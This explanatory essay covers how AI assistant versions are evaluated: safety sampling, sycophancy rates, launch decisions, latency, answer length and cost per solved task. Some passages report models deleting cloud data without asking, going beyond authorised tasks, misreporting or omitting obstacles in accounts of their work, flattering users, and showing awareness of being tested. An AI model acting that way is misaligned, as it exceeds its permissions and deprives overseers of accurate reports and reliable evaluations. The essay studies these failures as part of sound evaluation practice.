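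Stored tests cover only the dangers that someone thought to include, so a team also needs to read real conversations from the A/B test. Risk-weighted sampling helps reviewers find more bad answers for the same amount of reading. Suppose a million conversations contain 500 bad answers, and a classifier marks 10,000 conversations as risky, including 400 of the bad ones. Reviewers who read 2,000 conversations at random will find about one bad answer. If they read a random 1,000 of the risky conversations, they will find about 40. Since they read a tenth of the risky group, they can estimate that the whole group contains about 400.

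They should spend the other 1,000 readings on conversations that the classifier passed. They will probably find no bad answers, but there could still be almost 3,000 among the remaining 990,000. Risk-weighted sampling is therefore good for comparing how two versions handle recognised danger, but it gives little information about danger that the classifier misses. The team should also choose the risky conversations by what the user wrote before the assistant's first reply. Otherwise, a version that makes people more distressed, or makes them hide their distress, will change which conversations the reviewers see.

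Some failures appear only after many messages, for example when an assistant gradually comes to accept a user's delusion. Stored conversations can't test for this gradual change in a new version because the earlier replies are already fixed. For Astra, OpenAI had another model play a difficult user who reacts to each reply, in extended conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. OpenAI then measured the share of the assistant's messages that complied with its policies.

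Even when a high share of replies are safe, many conversations can contain an unsafe one. If 99% of replies are safe and failures are independent, 39% of conversations with 50 replies will contain at least one unsafe reply (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Failures probably cluster, which lowers the share of conversations affected but puts more unsafe replies in each affected conversation. Reporting the share of conversations with any unsafe reply, as well as the share of unsafe replies, would show how many conversations are affected.

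Replaying past work can also reveal rare failures without exposing anyone to them. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' records and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce the next step, with a language model simulating the software tools' responses. OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, in 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of Sol's. The gap is nearly four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

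A model may behave better because it recognises that it is being tested, though. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of these tasks, against 2.8% for Sol. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol when OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model showed this awareness, but this check can't detect awareness that a model doesn't write down.

### Sycophancy in live traffic

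Sycophancy is common enough to measure in a random sample of replies. OpenAI measured it this way in early A/B tests before releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, but had not done so for the flattering GPT-4o update. Replies from GPT-5's standard model were sycophantic 69% less often than those from the latest GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less often among paying users. On stored conversations, the sycophancy score fell 64%, from 0.145 to 0.052. Because the live and stored tests roughly agree, the improvement is less likely to have been confined to the test prompts.

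OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so if the same automated grader judged both tests, the results would miss any sycophancy that the grader misses. OpenAI called the live results preliminary and reported only relative decreases, so readers can't tell how often GPT-5 still flattered people.

### Reported or blocking?

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block a launch. Until then, it had mostly used its evaluations of hallucination and deception to track progress. In October it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for future models, but it did not announce a passing score.

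Without a published limit, the best evidence of whether a measure can block a launch is what happens when it gets worse:

| Model | Reported result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (standard model) | Less sycophancy than GPT-4o, but significantly worse on threatening hate and sexual exploitation | Released, with improvements promised |
| Claude Fable 5 | Some worse responses on suicide and self-harm | Released, with changes to its standing instructions |
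| Claude Sonnet 5 | Less sycophancy, slightly more discouraging responses | Released |
| Claude Opus 5 | User wellbeing comparable to Opus 4.8 | Released |
| GPT-6 Astra | Safer than GPT-5.6 Sol on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm | Released |

None of these measures stopped a release, although several got worse. OpenAI's researchers read GPT-5's outputs on sexual exploitation and judged the violations low in severity. Anthropic said that updates to the standing instructions used on claude.ai, its own website, had largely dealt with the problems in Fable 5. Such a fix is quick but may not reach people who use the model through another company's product. OpenAI has said that standing instructions affect a model's replies less than training does.

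Releasing a model despite a regression on a measure doesn't prove that the measure could never block a launch, because the regression may have been small. The Opus 5 and Astra releases are even weaker evidence. Anthropic found Opus 5 about level with its predecessor on wellbeing, with among the lowest rates of needless refusal of any recent model, and Astra improved, so we can't tell from either release whether a regression would have led the company to hold the model back.

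### The model that OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. In some tests, the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope or on how it reported its work to users.

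NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that, according to Jain, the model was less prone to "model laziness", such as giving up when a task became hard. OpenAI decided that this improvement did not make up for the failures, so it treated scope and honest reporting as vetoes.

The model might have scored well on user metrics. People like an agent that finishes difficult work, and if they believe its report that everything succeeded, they will rate it well and come back. An agent that uses a password without permission may also complete more tasks than one that stops to ask. Deception, which OpenAI had mostly just tracked in early 2025, had now helped to stop a flagship release.

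The company was already under scrutiny for security incidents involving its agents, which may have made it more cautious than usual. Reports of the decision include no scores or pass marks, so outsiders can't tell how far GPT-6.1 fell short.

The release of GPT-6.1's successor makes OpenAI's standard harder to infer. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after scrapping GPT-6.1, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the new model's system card, in which OpenAI reports that it performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing its work. GPT-6.2 may still have been much more honest than GPT-6.1, but OpenAI evidently doesn't require a new model to match the last released one on every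 measure of honest reporting.

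## How much delay, length and cost is a better answer worth?

A company has to trade accuracy against time and money, though it can refuse to trade honesty for anything. A language model usually answers better when it works on a question for longer, but the extra work delays the answer and uses more computing power. A version that gives better answers can therefore still be the wrong one to ship.

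### Where the waiting time goes

A model writes its answer one token at a time, so

time = time to first token + visible tokens ÷ speed.

Time to first token is the delay between sending a request and seeing the first piece of the answer. If it is 0.5 seconds and the model writes 60 tokens a second, a 300-token answer takes 5.5 seconds. A reasoning model first writes out its working, most of which the user never sees. At the same speed, 2,000 hidden tokens add 33 seconds, and all of that comes before the first visible word:

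| | First visible word | Complete answer |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.5 s | 5.5 s |
| 2,000 hidden tokens | 33.8 s | 38.8 s |
| The same, with an answer half as long | 33.8 s | 36.3 s |
| The same, on hardware twice as fast | 17.2 s | 19.7 s |

Shortening the visible answer hardly helps when most of the tokens are hidden. Writing speed also matters less than it seems once the answer has begun, because most readers immediately fall behind the model. Three hundred tokens are about 225 English words, which take nearly a minute to read at four words a second. Speed matters more to someone who is skimming or who needs a complete program before running it.

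The education charity Khan Academy tracks the median time to first token and the median time to full response for its AI tutor, Khanmigo (Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues, 2026, *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education*). A median doesn't show how slow the slowest requests are. If 95 requests in 100 take 6 seconds and the other five go from 20 seconds to two minutes, the median stays at 6 seconds, but some users will think the assistant has crashed.

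Time to first token is also easy to game. An assistant can reduce it by opening every reply with "Good question, let me look into that", which doesn't help the user any sooner. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), GPT-6 gained the ability in October 2026 to start answering while it was still thinking or using tools. This is an improvement if the early part of the answer is useful, but time to first token would fall even if it weren't. A team could instead have a judge mark where the reply first contains what the user asked for, and measure the time to that point.

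### Putting a price on a second

A better model is often slower, so an ordinary A/B test measures only the combined effect of the better answers and the longer wait. To separate them, a team can run a slowdown test, where everyone gets the current model and the only change is a delay added to the answers for a random group of users. Any difference between the groups then comes from the delay.

Suppose an extra second of delay lowers weekly return from 50.0% to 49.8%. At that rate, a new model that is two seconds slower has to raise weekly return by 0.4 points through better answers to offset the delay. Detecting a 0.2-point change takes about a million users in each group. A team could test fewer users by adding three seconds of delay and dividing the drop by three, but only if each second lowers weekly return by the same amount.

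Long before AI assistants, designers worked with three rough thresholds for waiting: a response within 0.1 seconds feels instant, one within a second preserves the user's train of thought, and after about ten seconds attention drifts. In web search, people notice delays above roughly a second and prefer to click on the page that loads faster, even when the content is identical. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) review these findings and question whether they apply to assistants, because people may take an assistant's pause as a sign that it is thinking.

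Their own experiment was a slowdown test with 240 people recruited online. Each completed three writing or advice tasks with GPT-4o, which began every answer after 2, 9 or 20 seconds and then wrote at a fixed 25 tokens a second. People who waited 2 seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful and less useful than people who waited longer did, but the delay made no difference to how they used the assistant. A team that used those ratings as its OEC would conclude that added delay is a benefit and slow its assistant down.

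However, the participants had agreed to finish their tasks, so they couldn't give up or try a rival, and each experienced only one delay. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) had 54 people talk to virtual characters with different delays, and found the opposite. About 57% favoured the characters that replied after 1.5 seconds, and 61% disliked those that took 6.5 seconds. Longer delays also made the characters seem less competent. Silence is probably more awkward in a spoken conversation, so the harm from an extra second may depend on the product.

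### What people do when answers are slow

*Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) uses congestion as a natural experiment on delay. It studies compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and can vote for the better answer. On some days a model's provider is overloaded, so the model's answers take longer for reasons unrelated to the visitor's question. The study measures how slow each answer was compared with what would be expected for its model and length, then uses the same model's slowness for other visitors that day to isolate the part due to congestion.

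Across 324,029 conversations, doubling the wait lowered the share of visitors who asked a second question by about 1.3 percentage points, from a base of 23%. The loss was concentrated in the longest waits. This breakdown uses all variation in speed, not only congestion, so it is weaker evidence of cause:

| Conversations, ordered by slowness | Median wait | Second questions, compared with the fastest tenth |
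|---|---|---|
| The fastest eight tenths | 10 to 40 s | Within half a point |
| The ninth tenth | 55 s | −0.9 points |
| The slowest tenth | 111 s | −3.6 points |

The models were the same, so people probably asked fewer follow-up questions because they decided some weren't worth another wait. Some of these questions may have had little value, and Chen and colleagues found no clear effect on whether visitors came back within a week. In a test of a new model, fewer follow-up questions can be a good sign if the model answers fully at the first attempt.

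They also examined 4.4 million ChatGPT replies from WildChat, a website that offered free access in exchange for the transcripts. The median reply took only 6 seconds. The share of users who sent another message was 1.4 percentage points lower for the second-fastest tenth of replies than for the fastest tenth, and 2.2 points lower for the slowest, so most of the loss came with the first small delay. The congestion estimate was clear for the old GPT-3.5 models but not for the GPT-4 generation. An estimate of the harm from delay on one product, or at one speed, may therefore be wrong for another.

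On compar:IA, waiting had no detectable effect on votes. A visitor who waits for two slow answers can only choose one, so side-by-side votes can't show the effect of a delay that applies to both. A team that chooses models by such comparisons has to measure separately how waiting affects users.

Khan Academy has run live tests of ways to make its AI tutor, Khanmigo, respond faster. Before Khanmigo replies to a student working on an exercise, a separate component called the Math Agent checks the mathematics. Udeshi and colleagues instructed the Math Agent to keep its notes under 50 words, which cut the median time to a full response by 32.7%. Students took 4.65% more turns per conversation (margin of error 2.98). In another test, skipping the Math Agent outside mathematics courses cut the wait by about 6% and raised turns by 2.6%.

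Extra turns also had causes other than speed. When the team removed the Math Agent's advice on how to tutor, the time to first token fell by just 7.9%, but turns rose by 7.7%. Khanmigo also became 85.5% less likely to give away the final answer before the student tried the problem. The share of students who were actively thinking, as judged by a language model, fell by 18%, apparently because more of them kept asking for the answer. Some of the extra turns were probably requests that the tutor was right to refuse.

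None of the three tests reported a significant change in whether students got the next question right, the tutor's main measure of success for exercises. *StudentBench* (2026) hints that speed could matter for learning. In 1,137 sessions of AI tutoring for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, faster replies were associated with more student messages, which were associated with more correct practice, which was associated with larger gains. Although the researchers adjusted for starting scores, they did not randomise the delays, so the pattern could arise because students who ask harder questions get slower replies and also learn less.

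### The penalty for an instant answer

The fastest and cheapest way to answer a common question is to reuse an earlier answer. A cache stores these answers and returns them when someone asks again, which saves nearly all the computing. From March 2026, compar:IA randomly answered some repeated questions from a cache. The stored text was meant to appear gradually, like a new answer, but a fault made it appear almost at once. The median time was 0.3 seconds, compared with 4.3 seconds for new answers to the same set of questions.

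Voters were less favorable to answers that appeared all at once than to answers they watched being written. Chen and colleagues found 265 stored texts that had received votes both ways. These texts won 57% of their decisive votes when people watched them being written and 29% when they appeared at once. Voters were also more likely to call the instant copies superficial, incomplete or incorrect, although the words were identical.

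The researchers can't say whether text that appears gradually is easier to follow or just looks as if more work went into it. Most of the repeated questions were short, and many were school exercises, so the penalty may be smaller elsewhere. Still, a team that judged a cache by ratings might reject it for reasons unrelated to the answers. Showing stored text at reading pace might remove the penalty, but if gradual text only looks like more work, the company would be adding a delay just to make the same answer seem better.

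### Why ChatGPT stopped choosing to reason

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT gained a router, which Fortune (2025) described as a behind-the-scenes system that switches to deeper reasoning when needed. The router increased the use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers, according to figures from Sam Altman reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. On 11 December, OpenAI removed automatic switching for users on the free plan and on Go, its cheapest subscription. These users then got GPT-5.2 Instant, a fast model, unless they turned reasoning on.

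OpenAI said in its release notes that the change would "maximize choice". According to The Decoder, which relayed a report by Wired, OpenAI also cited feedback from free and Go users who preferred the standard chat. An unnamed source told Wired that the router had reduced daily users because reasoning can take minutes. Gizmodo presented the change as a way to save money in *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. These explanations are compatible, and OpenAI has not published results showing how much each mattered.

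The saving could have been large. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that an ordinary reply uses 300 tokens and a reasoned one uses 2,300. If the share of reasoned replies rises from 1% to 7%, the average reply grows from 320 tokens to 440, which is 38% more output to pay for.

If daily use did fall, the cause was the waiting rather than worse answers, according to the source. An average across all users would also make any improvement hard to see. If the router sends an extra 6% of conversations to a reasoning model and their success rate rises by 5 percentage points, the overall success rate rises by only 0.3 points. A better test runs the router on the opening message in both groups but follows its choice only in the treatment group. The team can then compare only the conversations the router picked, where the full 5-point gain should appear.

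The router also forwarded messages from people who seemed distressed to models better suited to handle them, and a test of speed would not measure this. OpenAI said the forwarding was no longer necessary because GPT-5.2 Instant scored better on safety tests.

OpenAI continued to reduce waiting times for paying users. In January 2026 it shortened the thinking time of GPT-5.2's two lighter settings after observing that users preferred faster responses, and in February it shortened the standard setting's thinking time again. The January change also shortened the Extended setting by mistake, which OpenAI didn't restore until 4 February. People choose Extended because they want more thinking, so other users' preference for speed is weak evidence of what they want.

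### Why Claude Code went back to thinking longer

Anthropic tried a similar change with its coding agent and reversed it. In February 2026, Claude Code ran the new Opus 4.6 model at high effort by default. The model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, medium effort was slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks in internal tests. The company made medium the default on 4 March.

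Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added notices and made the effort setting more visible, but most people stayed on medium. On 7 April it restored high effort as the default, after hearing that users would rather start with more intelligence and turn it down for simple tasks. A company that judged preferences by the settings people used would have kept medium, but defaults strongly influence which setting people use, so usage doesn't show which level they would choose if asked.

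A separate bug makes the complaints harder to interpret. On 26 March, Anthropic began deleting old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so that they would resume faster. The bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive until a fix on 10 April. Some people who blamed the lower effort during that time may have been seeing the bug instead. The bug probably also raised costs, because each deletion stopped Claude from reusing stored computation. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their limits sooner.

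Anthropic found the complaints hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in feedback, and at first neither its staff's use of the product nor its tests reproduced the problems. It has since promised broader tests and gradual releases for any change that could trade away intelligence. It hasn't published an A/B comparison of medium and high effort, so the case for high effort rests on user feedback.

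### Why longer answers win comparisons

Reasoning makes the user wait for an answer, and a long answer also takes time to read. At 60 tokens a second, a model writes an extra 300 words in about seven seconds, but the user needs over a minute to read them. People who compare answers still tend to choose the longer one. In about 80,000 votes on compar:IA, Chen and colleagues found that an answer 2.7 times as long as the other won 13.9 percentage points more often, or 9.6 points for each doubling in length.

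Longer answers may deserve part of their advantage, because they are more likely to contain what the voter wanted. But people also judge work partly by the effort they think it took, and a page looks like more effort than a paragraph. A voter can quickly see that one answer covers more points, but checking whether those points are correct takes time. Someone who is only voting can also skim, which avoids most of the extra reading.

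To adjust for length, analysts estimate how much extra length raises an answer's chance of winning, then subtract that amount. Using the estimate from compar:IA,

adjusted win rate = measured win rate − 13.9 × ln(length ratio).

Suppose a new version wins 55% of comparisons with answers 1.5 times as long as the old version's. Adjusting for length subtracts 5.6 points, which leaves 49.4%, so the new version appears no better than the old one.

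That treats the whole advantage of length as bias. If half of it reflects useful content, the team should subtract only 2.8 points, and the new version still wins with 52.2%. The team can't tell from the votes which figure is right. It could find out by having an editor cut the padding from a sample of answers without removing any facts, then asking people to compare the originals with the trimmed answers. If people still prefer the padded answers, they are rewarding length itself.

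Some developers track length directly. *CharacterFlywheel* lists a token count among Meta's checks, to keep replies detailed but not wordy. Khan Academy measures the word count and reading level of Khanmigo's replies, and found in experiments that more readable replies led students to take more turns. In May 2026, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model to give more concise answers.

Shortening answers can also remove content. Opus 4.7 was wordier than its predecessor, and Anthropic says the extra words made it smarter on hard problems. To shorten its output, Anthropic added instructions to Claude Code that limited the model to 25 words between tool uses and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task needed more. The company found no harm in weeks of internal testing and released the change on 16 April. A broader set of tests then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic withdrew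 the limits on 20 April.

Khan Academy's 50-word limit on the Math Agent did not significantly increase mathematical errors. However, the language model used to find those errors missed 41% of them, so a small increase could still have gone unnoticed, even though the team corrected its estimates for detection mistakes. Whether a limit is safe depends on what the model leaves out to meet it. For example, even a short answer about a child's dose of paracetamol has to include the daily maximum as well as the amount per dose. A team can write a checklist of necessary facts for each of a few hundred stored questions and count how many facts each version omits. During the A/B test, it can also count how often users have to ask for something that a complete answer would have included.

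### The cost of a solved task

The company pays for hidden tokens as well as visible ones, so a better answer usually costs more to produce. Cost per answer is a poor basis for comparison, though, because a cheap answer that fails leads to another attempt. Suppose each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, each failure costs the user a further h in lost time, and the user tries again until the task is done. It takes 1/p attempts on average, of which (1 − p)/p fail, so

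expected cost per solved task = (c + (1 − p)h) ÷ p.

If h, the cost of a failed attempt, is $0.10, a model that costs $0.02 per attempt and succeeds 60% of the time costs $0.10 per solved task, including the cost of failures. A model that costs $0.05 per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time costs $0.067. The second model costs less per solved task whenever h is more than $0.04, which is the value of less than five seconds to someone whose time is worth $30 an hour.

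The result depends on who bears the cost of failure. If a company counts only its own computing costs, h is zero, and the cheaper model costs 3.3 cents per solved task, compared with 5.6 cents for the better one. Such a company will therefore choose a weaker model than its users would, until the failures make them leave.

The same formula works in seconds. Compare the 5.5-second answer from earlier with the 38.8-second reasoned one, and suppose that reasoning raises the success rate from 60% to 90%:

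| Time lost to each failure | Time per solved task, fast answer | Time per solved task, reasoned answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 23 s | 45 s |
| 61 seconds | 50 s | 50 s |
| 2 minutes | 89 s | 56 s |
| 10 minutes | 409 s | 110 s |

Reasoning saves time when a failure wastes more than about a minute of the user's time. That could explain why many ChatGPT users preferred quick answers while Claude Code's users wanted more thinking. Someone who asks how long to boil an egg loses little time by asking again, but a programmer may spend ten minutes finding a fault in bad code. The programmer can also do something else while the agent works, so each second of waiting may matter less to them.

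The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that the user notices each failure. A model that fails at a hard problem once will probably fail again, so retries with the cheap model are less useful than the formula implies. An unnoticed failure causes no retry, but it can cost far more than $0.10 if the user acts on a wrong answer.

OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* (July 2026) makes a similar argument to business customers. In it, finance chief Sarah Friar recommends adding up the full cost of the work, including employees' time, review and retries, then dividing by the number of tasks that met the required standard. She points out that a model with a low price per token may need more attempts or more checking. She also suggests recording whether each result was ready to use, needed correction or needed a person to finish it.

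The reasoning is sound, but it benefits OpenAI by encouraging customers to look past the price of its most expensive models. The essay promotes GPT-5.6, which had been released about a week earlier. In one comparison, the top GPT-5.6 model solved 72.7% of a set of long programming tasks and cost an estimated 36.2% less to run than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which solved 69.9%. That is about 39% less per solved task, but the estimate leaves out the employees' time that Friar says customers should count. Customers should measure costs and successes on their own work, using a standard that the seller didn't set.

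The team should divide each group's total cost by its number of solved tasks. Counting only the cost of successful tasks would leave out the money spent on failures. The team also needs a way to tell whether a task was solved, which is much easier for code with automated tests than for advice about a divorce.

### A limit or a price

A team can control delay and cost with a fixed limit, or it can put a price on each unit and subtract the total from the OEC. Suppose the limit is one extra second, or alternatively that each extra second costs 0.5 points of task success:

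| New version | Gain in task success | Extra delay | Under the limit | Score with a price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | +0.2 points | 0.9 s | Ships | −0.25 |
| Much better | +3.0 points | 1.5 s | Rejected | +2.25 |
| Very slow | +6.0 points | 10 s | Rejected | +1.0 |

The limit passes a version with a poor trade-off and fails one with a good trade-off, because it doesn't account for how much the answers improve. The price gives sensible results in both cases, but its result for the very slow version is doubtful. A price measured by adding one second may not apply to the tenth, and the compar:IA results suggest that long waits do disproportionate harm. Using a price for ordinary delays and a limit for the slowest few per cent of requests would address both problems. The limit would also have caught the apparent freezing in Claude Code, which an average could hide.

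Khan Academy treats delay as a secondary metric that can worsen a little if a primary metric improves. Its staff review the results of each test to decide whether the trade is worthwhile, without using a formula. This is flexible, but two reviewers could make different decisions from the same results. A written rule for how much delay a given improvement justifies would make their decisions consistent and let others question the rule.

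A team should check whether its OEC already reflects the harm from delay before subtracting a penalty for it. If the OEC is weekly return, people who dislike waiting will already have come back less often during the test, so a penalty would count the same harm twice. A penalty is then justified only for harm that appears after the test ends. If the OEC is task success or a side-by-side vote, delay may hardly affect it, so a penalty is necessary.

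Inference cost never shows up in users' behaviour, so it always needs a price or a limit. If 800 million people each send 20 messages a week, an extra tenth of a cent per answer costs $16 million a week. A price in the OEC works well when the company can buy more computing at a steady rate. When it has run out of chips, each extra request slows everyone else's answers, so a hard limit makes more sense. *A Strategic Decision Framework for Enterprise LLM Adoption* (Trusov, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) accordingly lists the share of processors in use as a guardrail and time to first token as an ordinary performance metric.

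The company can also let users choose how long to wait for a better answer. Since September 2025, ChatGPT has had a setting for how long its reasoning models think, and paying users can also decide whether the fast model may switch to deeper reasoning on its own. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced a $500-a-month plan that includes a faster service for GPT-6 Astra. The plan's price doesn't measure how much users would pay to save a second, because the plan also includes the highest usage allowance and its subscribers probably don't value their time as the average free user does.
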